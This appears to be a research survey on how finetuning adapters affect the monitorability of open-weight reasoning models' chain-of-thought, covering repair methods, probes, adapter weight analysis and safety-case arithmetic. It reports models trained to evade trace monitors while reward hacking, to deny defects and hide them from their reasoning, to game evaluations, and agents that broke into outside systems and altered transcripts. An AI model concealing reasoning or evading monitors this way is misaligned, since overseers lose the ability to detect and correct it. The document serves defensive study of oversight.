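Most open-weight developers begin reasoning training with SFT on long example traces, then use RL with rewards for correct answers. Many add a final round of training for helpfulness, safety and style. The table shows what the developers of six models from 2025 disclosed about training pressure on the reasoning trace.

| Model | Supervised training | Rewards that applied to the trace |
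|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Kept readable traces; later removed mixed languages, long paragraphs and code blocks | Consistent language; harmlessness |
| Qwen3 | Removed guesswork, incomprehensible text and traces that contradicted the answer | Not stated |
| GLM-4.5 | Combined separate models for reasoning, chat and agent tasks | Not stated |
| MiniMax-M1 | Long traces, with few details | A reward model scored the traces |
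| Llama Nemotron | Long traces mixed with tasks that need no reasoning | Format; otherwise not stated |
| Kimi K2 | Helpful, harmless and honest examples | Brevity; otherwise not stated |

DeepSeek's harmlessness reward put pressure on R1's traces of a kind that OpenAI tries to avoid. It may have taught R1 to leave harmful intentions out of its traces, or made R1 less likely to have them. Nobody can tell which without a version of R1 trained without this reward. MiniMax's reward model scored long traces higher, and M1 repeatedly learned to exploit this during training, so the developers had to keep adjusting the reward.

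Filtering the examples is a milder form of pressure. It should make traces easier to read, but it can also remove evidence of why a model gave an answer. For example, a model's trace might show that it gave a flattering answer to please the user. If the developer discards that trace and keeps a tidier one for the same answer, the next model learns to flatter without revealing the reason in its trace. These developers haven't published comparisons showing how often this happens.

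Qwen3's developers trained it to answer without reasoning when the prompt contains a particular tag. Twist and colleagues later found that Qwen3-8B lost more of its maths traces when the finetuning examples contained empty reasoning markers than when they contained none. Llama-R1-8B showed the opposite pattern. Perhaps the empty markers reinforced Qwen3's earlier training to answer without reasoning, but Twist and colleagues did not test this explanation.

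Open-weight models evidently differ in monitorability before anyone adapts them. GLM-5.2 scored nearly twice as high as Kimi-K2-Thinking in Van Deventer and colleagues' tests on science questions with hints. A third party can't infer such differences from the developer's description of training. In April 2026, OpenAI released datasets and code for part of its test suite and added results to its system cards for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Anyone with a model's weights can run the public tests, so a deployer could use the original model's scores as a baseline for adapters.

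### Adapters in use

The experiments show what particular kinds of finetuning can do to a trace, but not how often those effects occur in practice. There appears to be no published survey of the reasoning traces of adapters on public model hubs, systematic audit of finetuned derivatives for monitorability, or study of the most popular derivatives' traces.

The closest evidence comes from studies that used released derivatives. Llama-R1-8B, itself a finetuned Llama model, often failed to produce a valid trace on chemistry questions even before Twist and colleagues trained it further. Zeng and colleagues tested the L1 versions of Qwen3-8B that L1's developers had released, but examined their behavior, not their traces. Researchers chose these few models for convenience, so they can't be treated as representative of the adapters that people use.

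An estimate of prevalence needs to combine two kinds of information. If $w_k$ is the share of adapters trained with recipe $k$, and $d_k$ is the share of those that lose a given amount of monitorability, the overall share is

$$\sum_k w_k d_k$$

The experiments give rough values for some of the $d_k$, but almost nothing is known about the $w_k$. Suppose three quarters of all adapters trained on answers without traces stop producing traces, as three of Twist and colleagues' four models did on chemistry questions. If 10% of adapters for reasoning models use such data, at least 7.5% of all adapters for these models have the problem. If 80% do, the figure is at least 60%. No published evidence rules out either share, and the three-quarters figure is itself a guess based on four small models.

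The share of damaged adapters could be very different from the share of responses without a useful reasoning trace, because a few popular adapters may handle far more requests than thousands of others combined. Many classifiers run with reasoning turned off, so the state of their traces hardly matters.

A survey of public hubs would help, but it would miss adapters that companies keep private and probably many failures, since people are less likely to publish a model that has obviously broken. The published adapters could be unusually good at their tasks and still produce empty reasoning traces, because a finetuner who checks only accuracy has no reason to discard such an adapter.

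Estimating how many adapters produce empty traces would be fairly easy. A random sample of 300 adapters would give the share to within about 6 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If none of the 300 produced empty traces, the true share would probably be below 1%. Testing whether traces hide an influence would take much more work. With 60 samples per question, as in OpenAI's revised method, 100 questions would require 6,000 responses from each adapter, or 1.8 million in total. The surveyors would also need to test the original models, since some of their traces may have been uninformative before finetuning.

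Companies that host their customers' finetuned models could produce some of these figures more easily, because they know which training examples contained traces and can count empty traces without publishing anyone's data. They can't do this for models that customers download and run elsewhere, which Tinker allows.

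## Experiments in restoring monitorability and checking finetuned models

A deployer who finds that an adapter has made a model's reasoning trace less informative can discard the adapter, losing whatever the model learned from it, or try to repair the model. Masking the loss protects traces only during finetuning, and prompts that ask for openness work best when the operator knows what the model should disclose. Two papers from October 2026 instead report training models to write more informative traces. A deployer can also examine the model's internal activity or the adapter's weights instead of the trace.

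### Rewarding a trace for predicting the output

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues propose an extra stage of RL that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ traces and an output after each one. Attempt $i$, with trace $z_i$ and output $o_i$, earns the reward

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{in})/n}$$

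Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model writes output $o_i$ after the prompt and trace $z_k$, and $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens. The reward compares the probability of an output after its own trace with its average probability after all $n$ traces.

Suppose there are eight attempts, and one output has a probability of 80% after its own trace and 10% after each of the other seven. The average is 18.75%, so the logarithm is log(0.8/0.1875), or about 1.45. If the traces are so vague that the output is equally likely after any of them, the logarithm is 0. The average of this logarithm over many attempts estimates the conditional mutual information between trace and output, which is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for a reader who already knows the prompt.

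The formula uses only the model's own probabilities, so the trainer needs no monitor, labelled examples or list of bad behaviours. This suits a third party who doesn't know what the model might be leaving out. Because the reward doesn't depend on a monitor, the model also can't raise it by learning what a particular monitor misses.

High mutual information isn't enough for monitorability, however, as *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) points out. A trace in a private code could predict the output perfectly and still be useless to a monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues therefore add a constraint:

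$$\max_\theta\ \text{LCVaR}_\alpha(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\chi^2}\big(\pi_\theta(o \mid x,z)\ \|\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x,z)\big) \le \epsilon$$

$\text{LCVaR}_\alpha$ (lower conditional value at risk) is the average reward over the least informative share $\alpha$ of traces, here three quarters, so improving traces that are already good does not raise it. The constraint compares the probability of output $o$ after prompt $x$ and trace $z$ under the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, with its probability under a copy from before this stage, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The divergence $D_{\chi^2}$ measures how far the model's outputs after a given trace have moved from the copy's, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on that divergence. If the model began using an ordinary word with a secret meaning, the outputs after that word would change, which would push the divergence toward the limit.

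*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) objects that mutual information can reward content unrelated to what a monitor is looking for. For example, a trace that states the final answer early predicts the output very well but may not reveal that a hint determined the answer.

### Repairing three damaged models

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues first damaged models in three ways, then applied the repair.

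To make the compressed model, they used a rank-32 adapter on Tinker to shorten gpt-oss-120b's traces. A judge model scored each trace from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output) and for legibility, and they took the geometric mean of the two scores. On hard science questions, 200 steps of compression lowered the average from 3.79 to 3.48. The repair recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the token savings. It recovered 42% of the loss on a broad exam benchmark and 24% on competition maths, neither of which was in the training data.

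These results are weaker than the abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability. They are also hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. An appendix table gives the repaired model a score of 3.465 on the science questions, slightly below the 3.480 that the main text gives for the compressed model before repair. The two scores may come from different scoring runs, but the discrepancy is a reason for some caution about the percentages. The scores also measure only how complete and readable a trace looks to a judge, and don't test whether a monitor would catch anything.

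The other two experiments did measure this. In one, RL had taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass the visible tests for short programming problems while evading a monitor. A program counted as a hack if it passed the visible tests but failed the full set. In the other, training on Haskins and colleagues' documents had taught gpt-oss-120b to deny product defects and keep them out of its reasoning. The table gives percentages before and after repair. Its last row can be calculated from the other two rows.

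| Outcome | Trained against a monitor | Trained on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that hack or deny a defect | 86.3 → 26.6 | 55.6 → 24.5 |
| Share of those that the monitor caught | 1.4 → 37.4 | 39.5 → 93.1 |
| Hacks or denials that it missed, as a share of all responses | 85 → 17 | 34 → 2 |

The repair worked much better on the model trained on documents, but the repaired model still denied defects in 24.5% of conversations about faulty products, compared with 0.7% for the original gpt-oss-120b. On the programming task, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks, and its false alarms rose slightly, from 2.9% to 3.9%.

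Much of the improvement came from better behaviour rather than more open accounts of bad behaviour. On the programming task, the repair raised the share of correct programs from 11% to 49%. To find out why, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues gave the repaired model's traces to the damaged model and had it write the code. The damaged model solved 48% of the problems with these traces and 12% with its own. It could evidently already turn a good plan into working code, and the repair taught it to write such plans.

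This is good news for a deployer, but a repair stage that changes behaviour this much may also change what a customer paid for.

The constraint also mattered. Without it, the monitor caught 54.5% of hacks with 20.1% false alarms, a g-mean² of about 0.44, compared with 0.36 for the full method. But only 21% of the programs were correct, because many hacks had turned into ordinary wrong answers. Comparing the two versions on g-mean² alone would therefore favor the less useful model. The unconstrained runs varied a great deal, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

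### Results on undamaged models

The same training can make an ordinary model somewhat easier to monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues applied it to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, separately for each of three benchmarks of harmful requests. They then had monitors read part of a trace and predict whether the response would be unsafe.

The better of the two monitors, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, improved on all three benchmarks. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe cases) rose from 64–68% to 70–75%. A probe that read the model's activations also improved. Unsafe responses became rarer on two benchmarks and remained about as common on the third. A monitor that is wrong in a quarter or more of cases is still a weak safeguard, though predicting a response from half-finished reasoning is harder than judging a complete trace.

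They also tested whether the model's reasoning influenced its answers more after training, by checking whether adding a passage of reasoning changed the probability of the final answer. For the original gpt-oss-120b on science questions, the share of traces with at least one passage that changed this probability rose from 41.9% to 45.5%. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely, and the traces grew from 71 sentences to 115, so the added length may explain the whole difference.

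### The risk of only looking monitorable

According to Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, a good repair should improve the least informative traces as well as the average, preserve useful behaviour, and not make the model better at manipulating its traces. Without the last condition, a model might learn to write traces that look open while keeping the ability to conceal something when it matters. The researchers acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee this condition.

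Leaving monitors out of the training helps because it gives the model no specific monitor to evade, but there is little evidence that the condition holds. On science questions from CoT-Control, the compressed model followed 6.1% of instructions about its reasoning, after adjustment for length, and the repaired versions followed 6.0% and 7.0%. This is some evidence that the repair doesn't increase controllability much, but controllability predicts monitorability poorly, and nobody instructed the repaired models to hide anything.

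The higher detection rates are real for the behaviours tested, because hidden tests and known defects identified the bad cases without using the trace. But they don't rule out selective concealment either, since a model capable of it might do equally well on these tests. A better test would tell the repaired model to conceal its reasoning, as Yong and colleagues did with their persona-trained model, and compare it with the original.

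### How much of the influence a monitor really catches

Fu and colleagues also train models to be easier to monitor, but they first correct a problem in measuring the improvement. In the earlier example of an intervention evaluation, a hint raises the share of D answers from 25% to 85%. At least 60 of every 85 D answers are then due to the hint, so a monitor that flags 60 of the 85 receives a perfect score under OpenAI's scoring.

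Up to 25 of those 60 flags may have fallen on answers that the model would have given anyway. The monitor therefore found between 35 (58%) and all 60 of the answers that the hint caused.

The general version uses $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the rates of the target answer without and with the hint. The share of target answers that must be due to the hint is at least $R = (p_1 - p_0)/p_1$. If the monitor flags a share $T$ of the target answers when the hint is present, its causal recall $r_c$, the share of hint-caused answers that it catches, must satisfy

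$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{T + R - 1}{R}\right\} \le r_c \le \min\left\{1,\ \frac{T}{R}\right\}$$

OpenAI's score uses the upper end of the range. In the example, $R$ and $T$ are both 0.71, so the range is 58% to 100%. According to Fu and colleagues, OpenAI researchers independently derived equivalent bounds the same month.

The bounds assume that the two sets of runs differ only in the hint. The model, question, sampling settings, answer-checking method and monitor must stay the same, and each run must start afresh. The hint can push the model in more than one direction. The bounds hold for true probabilities, so estimating them from small samples adds uncertainty. Discarding malformed responses can also distort the rates, especially for finetuned models, because many of them leave traces empty or unfinished.

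Here, the hint "caused" an answer only if the model would not have given that answer without the hint. Cases where the model used the hint but would have guessed D anyway don't count. Guan and colleagues also count those cases, which is why the hint accounts for 94% of the D answers in their version but 71% here.

If the model never gives the target answer without the hint, the two bounds are equal. Choosing target answers that the model rarely gives without the hint can therefore make a test for adapters more precise.

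### Cheap adapters that raise monitorability

Fu and colleagues built 3,810 pairs of training prompts. The two prompts in each pair were the same except that one had added text, which supplied missing evidence, suggested an answer, pressed the model to underperform or gave it an incentive to deceive. The team trained three models in three ways.

For SFT, a copy of the model received private guidance to explain what role the added text played in its answer, including when it rejected or ignored the text. The model then learned to write such explanations without the guidance. For RL, a judge model read the trace and the answer separately, and responses earned more reward when both showed the influence of the added text. For on-policy self-distillation, the model wrote its own responses, and a frozen copy with the private guidance provided a training signal for each token of the trace.

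Rank-32 adapters were enough for SFT on all three models and for RL on the largest. The table shows scores averaged over three monitors. Each score is the product of one of the bounds on causal recall and the monitor's true negative rate on runs with the added text, so it differs slightly from g-mean².

| Model and method | Score from upper bound | Score from lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, SFT | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.63 → 0.71 |
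| Qwen3.5-9B, SFT | 0.67 → 0.70 | 0.63 → 0.67 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B), SFT | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.37 → 0.46 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B), RL | 0.46 → 0.66 | 0.37 → 0.53 |

The upper score rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, and the lower score rose in 26. The SFT run for Qwen3.5-9B used about 6.2 million tokens, which would cost less than $3 at Tinker's July 2026 rate for Qwen3-8B, excluding the cost of generating and screening the examples. So an adapter can improve traces at the same size and price as adapters that damage them.

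Results varied widely between tasks. When Qwen3-32B monitored Qwen3.5-9B after SFT, the upper score rose on five of the twelve tasks, fell on five and stayed the same on two. It rose from 0.32 to 0.80 on a deception task but fell from 0.40 to 0.19 on questions with added factual evidence. Without the deception task, the average upper score would have fallen slightly. The conclusion can also depend on which bound is used. In one test of Qwen3.5-4B after self-distillation, the upper score rose by 12 points out of 100 while the lower score fell by 6.

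A model that discloses more doesn't necessarily behave better. In one example, the model has to write the main selling point for a VPN app that secretly collects user data, and the prompt warns that downloads may suffer if it doesn't mention privacy. The original Qwen3.5-9B reasoned that it must refuse to deceive anyone, then promoted the app's privacy anyway. The three trained versions also promoted privacy, but in their traces they linked this to the pressure for downloads. All three monitors flagged every trained version's trace in all four readings, but together they flagged the original's trace in only one of twelve.

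The RL method goes further in this direction, because it gives the highest reward to a model that follows the added text and discloses that it did. A model that ignores pressure to deceive gets a lower reward than one that deceives openly. Fu and colleagues don't test whether this makes models easier to pressure, and they note that the reward doesn't protect general accuracy. The reward also depends on a judge's reading of the trace, a kind of training pressure that Baker and colleagues warned about, though here it favours disclosure. Fu and colleagues used different models as monitors in the evaluation, so the gains aren't specific to the training judge. They did not test models instructed to conceal their reasoning or evade a monitor.

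### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input instead of its text. It learns from labelled examples which activation patterns go with misbehaviour. Anyone who runs open weights can train and use one, but a customer of a developer's finetuning service usually can't.

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, presented at ICML 2026, tests probes on open models whose training rewarded both success at a task and a clean verdict from a trace monitor. One test environment had programming problems with honest solutions, and the other let the model earn the reward only by hacking. The models learned to write harmless-looking traces and continued to hack. Linear probes on activations from the reasoning still had high recall after the monitor stopped working.

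The abstract gives no figure for this recall and no false alarm rate. High recall alone means little, because a probe that flagged every response would catch every hack. The environment where the model could earn the reward only by hacking may also have produced few responses without hacks, which are needed to measure false alarms.

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) finetuned versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to rely on hints. Some versions wrote out their reasoning, some answered directly, and some reasoned in internal states that they never turned into words. A probe on the activations for the answer was the most consistently good monitor across all of them. This suggests a way to check models that stop writing traces after finetuning, as Twist and colleagues' models did on chemistry questions. However, the deployer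 would need labelled examples of the behaviour, and a much larger model might represent it differently.

A trace monitor did as well as the probe on maths problems, where a model that copied a hint often wrote reasoning that didn't match its answer. On general-knowledge questions, many lines of reasoning can support the same answer, so there was less mismatch to detect.

Someone who has only a model's reasoning text can probe the activations of a different model as it reads that text. *A False Average* (2026) describes linear probes on open-weight Qwen3 monitors reading traces that disguised a hack. The probes reached an AUC of 0.94 on the 8-billion-parameter monitor and 0.98 on the 32-billion-parameter one, while the monitors' own verdicts reached only 0.57 and 0.69. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest solution, and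 0.5 is chance. The reason for the probes' advantage is unknown, because a control experiment could not confirm that the monitors recognised the hacks and that the innocent-sounding traces then changed their verdicts.

Internal probes can also fail. Ferreira and colleagues' probes lost accuracy on unfamiliar general-knowledge questions, and *The Obfuscation Atlas* finds that models trained against deception detectors can learn to evade them.

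### Inferring an adapter's purpose from its weights

A deployer may be able to learn something about an adapter before running it. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tested whether the weights reveal what an adapter was trained to do. Paul made 38 adapters, mostly of rank 8, for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten came from SFT on good responses. Most of the rest came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response in each pair. For these, Paul reversed the preferences so that the model learned to favour the harmful or unhelpful response.

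Singular value decomposition splits an adapter's correction to a weight matrix, $\Delta W = BA$, into separate directions:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is the strength of one component, $v_i$ is the input pattern it responds to, and $u_i$ is the direction in which it pushes the layer's output. Paul trained a classifier on these strengths and on the angles between each adapter's directions and those of a typical healthy adapter. The angles were the most informative, while the strengths mainly reflected how long training had lasted.

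The classifier separated healthy adapters from harmful ones without error on 11 test adapters. With so few, the true error rate could be as high as about 24%. The healthy adapters were also the only ones trained with SFT, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the training method instead of the harm.

The comparison between reversed harmlessness and reversed helpfulness avoids this problem because both used DPO with the same settings. The classifier again ranked all five test adapters correctly, but a random ranking of three adapters of one kind and two of the other would be correct one time in ten. A separate analysis of all the DPO adapters found the same separation, which is better evidence. But adapters with the same aim differed mainly in how long they had trained, so the separation may reflect the dataset more than the aim.

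The method failed completely on adapters that Paul built without ordinary training, by writing a direction from the model's activations directly into them. A classifier trained on DPO adapters rated every one of these as healthier than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. These adapters made the model produce incoherent text, so the result may be weak evidence about working adapters from other training methods. But a deployer who doesn't know how a third party trained an adapter can't assume that the classifier will work on it.

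Adapters that the classifier rated as abnormal tended to make the model comply with more harmful requests (a rank correlation of 0.72). The model complied with 27% of these requests on average when it used adapters with reversed harmlessness preferences, compared with 11% for healthy adapters. None of the adapters was meant to change how a model reasons, and the base model isn't a reasoning model. Applying the idea to monitorability would require a collection of adapters made with each of the common training methods, with their effects on reasoning traces already measured.

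### Durability under further finetuning

A developer might repair a model, or train it to disclose more, before releasing its weights. The benefit to oversight then depends on whether the improvement survives finetuning by others, which none of these studies tested. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues list robustness to later training as future work, and Fu and colleagues evaluated their finished models without further training.

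Indirect evidence gives little reason for confidence. Qwen3-8B lost nearly all its reasoning traces in chemistry within 400 steps of ordinary finetuning, although its developer had trained it extensively to reason. In Sheikh's experiments, ordinary instructions suppressed a model's reasoning, and five updates restored most of the lost accuracy. A habit of disclosure learned through a small adapter is probably no harder to remove, since nothing in the ordinary SFT loss would preserve it.

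Later training doesn't always reduce monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that RL on tasks with checkable answers can raise monitorability by itself, though very hard tasks brought almost no gain and longer traces during training may reduce it. Fu and colleagues report that the effect also depends strongly on the mix of training data.

The checks have a similar problem, because further finetuning changes a model's activations and a probe trained beforehand may need new labelled examples. A second round of training on the same adapter would also produce something like an adapter with mixed objectives, which Paul did not test.

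For now, it is safest to run the repair after all other finetuning. A company that hosts its customers' adapters could run it after each customer's training, and a deployer could run it on a downloaded adapter, then check that the adapter still does its job. The repair may cost more than the original finetuning. The settings for the repair on programming problems imply about 192,000 attempts. At 1,000 tokens per attempt and Tinker's July 2026 rate for Qwen3-8B, that is around $84 in training charges, plus the cost of generating the attempts. Nobody can force users who finetune open weights themselves to run the repair afterward.

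Testing durability directly would be cheap by comparison. Researchers could finetune one of Fu and colleagues' trained models and its original version on a few thousand answers without traces, and run the same monitors on both models before and after. At the same rate and length, three passes over Twist and colleagues' 2,674 chemistry questions would cost about $3.50 per model in training charges. Both models might lose their traces, so researchers would need to compare them to see whether the trained one keeps any of its advantage.

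## What a safety case can claim after third-party finetuning

Nobody has shown that a repaired model stays monitorable after a third party finetunes it. This matters for any safety case that depends on reading the model's reasoning. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear power industries rely on safety cases, and AI developers are starting to write them.

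In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes models more complex in ways that are hard to foresee. In a November study, OpenAI called monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

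### A chain of claims

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) starts from four arguments a developer might make for a system's safety: the system can't cause a catastrophe (inability), supervision would prevent it from causing one (control), it reliably wouldn't choose to cause one (trustworthiness), or another AI system that people trust judges it safe (deference). Developers have mostly relied on inability, which gets harder to defend as models improve.

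Schulz would therefore apply the inability argument only to the model without its written reasoning. If the model can't do a dangerous task without writing its reasoning down, and a monitor catches that reasoning whenever it appears, the model can't do the task unnoticed. The argument still holds if the written reasoning contains irrelevant material or the model does harmless work internally.

For a model in use, a monitoring argument needs four claims to hold together. A harmful act leaves a sign in the trace, either because the act needs written reasoning or because the model discloses it anyway. The trace reaches the monitor. The monitor recognises the sign. Then a person or an automatic safeguard acts on the alert in time. The probability of stopping a harmful act is a product:

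$$P(\text{stopped}) = P(\text{sign}) \times P(\text{reaches monitor} \mid \text{sign}) \times P(\text{flag} \mid \text{reaches monitor}) \times P(\text{timely action} \mid \text{flag})$$

If the four probabilities are 0.95, 0.99, 0.90 and 0.98, their product is 0.83, so about one harmful act in six gets through even though each probability is at least 0.90. If finetuning leaves only 60% of responses with a trace, and harmful acts lose their traces as often as other responses do, the probability of a sign falls from 0.95 to 0.57 and the product falls to 0.50.

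Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about CoT oversight should name the property they tested and the kind of access they had, then label each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. These labels suit finetuned models well because a link supported by evidence about the original model becomes an assumption about the finetuned one as soon as the weights change, even if the finetuning turns out to have done no harm.

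### Which links an adapter can break

A small adapter can easily remove a model's tendency to make disclosures in its chain of thought. Training on answers without reasoning traces, on reasoning in character, and on documents about a monitor each had this effect, though only the documents were related to monitoring.

The argument from necessity holds up better, but its evidence also goes out of date. To establish it, Schulz would run the usual tests for dangerous capabilities while preventing the model from reasoning in writing. These tests can overestimate what the model can do without written reasoning if it does its working in the answer instead of the trace. They can also underestimate the model if it underperforms on purpose, or if the testers don't let it write meaningless filler, which gives it more room to compute.

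Finetuning can change the ability that these tests measure, as it did when Twist and colleagues' models learned to answer chemistry questions without a reasoning trace. If a developer has shown that a model needs written reasoning for a dangerous task, that result is much weaker evidence about a version finetuned on answers in the same field. However, answering exam questions is far easier than causing most catastrophes, and no experiment has shown a small adapter teaching a model to carry out a long, dangerous project without writing anything.

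Schulz adds that RL against a monitor can teach a model to evade it, so a developer must estimate how much training pressure evasion would take and whether the model's training has already applied that much. There is no rigorous way to compare the two amounts. A third party's training adds an unknown amount of pressure after the developer has made the estimate.

The trace may also never reach the monitor, even without finetuning. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its current CoT monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The system was not running at the time. METR investigated afterwards and found that agents had made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.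 An adapter can also keep the trace from the monitor accidentally, by teaching a model to put its working in the answer. Software that finds the trace by its markers will then send the monitor nothing.

The monitor may also fail to recognise a sign that does reach it. An alarm threshold that suits the original model may not suit a finetuned one that reasons in terse notes, another language or a house style, and a deployer with dozens of adapters might not reset it for each one. Some monitors perform poorly even before any finetuning. Li and colleagues' jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect security analyses as incorrect. With a stricter rubric, it erred the other way and accepted almost none of the analyses. Many finetuners work in specialist fields like this one, where a general-purpose monitor is most likely to lack the necessary expertise.

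Even a good monitor achieves little if the response is slow. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI now has a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

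An adapter can overwhelm staff with false alarms without changing how they respond to an alert. Suppose a security company's adapter makes a model discuss software exploits in ordinary work, and false alarms rise from 1% to 10% of requests. For every 10,000 requests, staff then have about 1,000 harmless cases to review instead of 100.

### Who can still make the argument

The table applies Li and colleagues' labels to an adapted model that nobody has retested.

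| Claim | Downloaded weights: developer's case | Developer's finetuning service: developer's case | Third party's adapter: deployer's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts leave a sign | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| The trace reaches the monitor | Unsupported | Supported while the developer hosts the model | Supported if the deployer keeps raw traces |
| The monitor recognises the sign | Unsupported | Assumed | Assumed |
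| Someone acts in time | Unsupported | Supported if the developer has tested its response | Depends on the deployer's staff |

When users download the weights, the developer has no monitor in place, so its safety case can't rest on one. The developer could learn a lot about the original model's behavior by reading thousands of traces before release, but someone else's adapter can change that behavior. This leaves the inability argument, which has to cover everything users could plausibly finetune the model to do. If the developer can't defend that argument, the safety case can't use readable traces in its place.

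A user who runs the model privately can still make their own safety case. For example, a hospital could monitor its adapted model for mistakes and unauthorised actions, but this monitoring would not protect outsiders from misuse by the hospital.

A developer that finetunes and hosts models for customers is in the best position to make a safety case, because it has the original model, the training data, the reward and every raw trace, and can test each finetune before the customer uses it. Its claim is weaker if customers can download the model, as Tinker's can. Any test Tinker ran would cover the model only as it was when downloaded, not after further training or with the customer's monitor.

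Hosting the finetuning isn't enough to support a safety case, because the host also has to check the right things. Screening training data for harmful content would not protect monitorability, since chemistry answers and maths solutions in the voice of a librarian would pass any such screen. A host would learn more by counting the training examples that contain reasoning traces, checking whether the grader sees the trace, and measuring the share of empty traces on the customer's kind of task. It could then compare the model's monitorability before and after finetuning.

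OpenAI's published procedure includes such a check for its own models. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training, before release, and before staff may use a model outside the isolated research environment. Customers finetune a model after all of these tests, so the results describe only the model they started from. OpenAI also investigates suspicious use after release, with AI agents and human reviewers who can connect evidence from several accounts. This might catch a harmful finetune that no test was designed to detect, but only after it has been in use.

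A deployer who installs a third party's adapter has to repeat the developer's testing with less information, though OpenAI's public test sets help. The deployer can also ask the third party about its data and rewards, but any answers the deployer can't verify become assumptions in the safety case.

The deployer's task is easier in one respect, because a safety case covers only a stated use. An adapter that sorts headlines and has no access to tools hardly needs a CoT monitor. If the same deployer connects an adapted model to its customers' email, the model's reasoning traces matter far more, and the evidence from headline sorting doesn't apply there.

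### The arithmetic of retesting

Suppose a monitor misses a share $p$ of a finetuned model's harmful acts. The probability that it catches all of $n$ independent test cases is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Sixty tests without a miss support a claim that the monitor misses at most 5% of cases, and 300 support a claim of at most 1%. One miss in 60 tests raises the bound from 5% to about 7.7%.

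Only runs in which the adapted model misbehaves can show how often the monitor misses misbehaviour. If the model misbehaves in one run out of ten, collecting 300 such cases takes about 3,000 runs. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 3 million tokens for one behaviour and 30 million for ten, the same number used to train the $13 finetune on 10,000 examples. The computing cost is therefore modest, even with the monitor's own tokens added. Preparing tests whose right answers are known independently of the trace probably costs more, although a host can reuse them for many adapters.

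The number of tests needed depends heavily on their purpose. In Yong and colleagues' experiment, the monitor caught about 72% of the persona-trained model's side tasks. At that rate, it has only a 4% chance of catching ten out of ten, so a handful of tests would usually expose damage on that scale.

Certifying a good result is much harder. The same monitor caught about 99% of the original model's side tasks, and at that rate it would catch all of 60 side tasks only 55% of the time. To have a 90% chance of catching all of 300, it could miss no more than about one in 2,850. A pass mark of zero misses would therefore reject many adapters that had done no harm. A deployer who only wants to know whether an adapter has lowered the monitor's catch rate would do better to compare the rates for the adapted and original models. If the rate fell from 90% to 72%, about 70 cases from each model would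 give an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

Each bound covers one adapter and one behaviour. If a host tested 300 adapters once each and the monitor missed nothing, the result would support a claim only about the average adapter. If one adapter in a hundred had lost its traces completely and the monitor caught everything on the rest, the average miss rate would be only 1%, but customers with the damaged adapters would have no working monitor.

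Testing several behaviours also lowers confidence in the overall claim. If the host computes a separate 95% bound for each of ten behaviours, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 40%. To keep 95% confidence in all ten, the host must use a bound of about $5.3/n$ instead of $3/n$, which takes 530 clean tests per behaviour to reach 1%.

### Tests that the model recognises

The calculation assumes that test cases resemble the harmful acts a monitor will face in use. That assumption fails if the model can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report AISI published in May, calls this evaluation gaming and finds that it already threatens the validity of some audits.

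Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of the tests and writes openly in all of those. In the others, and in real use, the monitor misses a share $p$ of harmful acts. The chance of a miss in a random test is then $(1-r)p$, and a perfect result supports only

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-r)}$$

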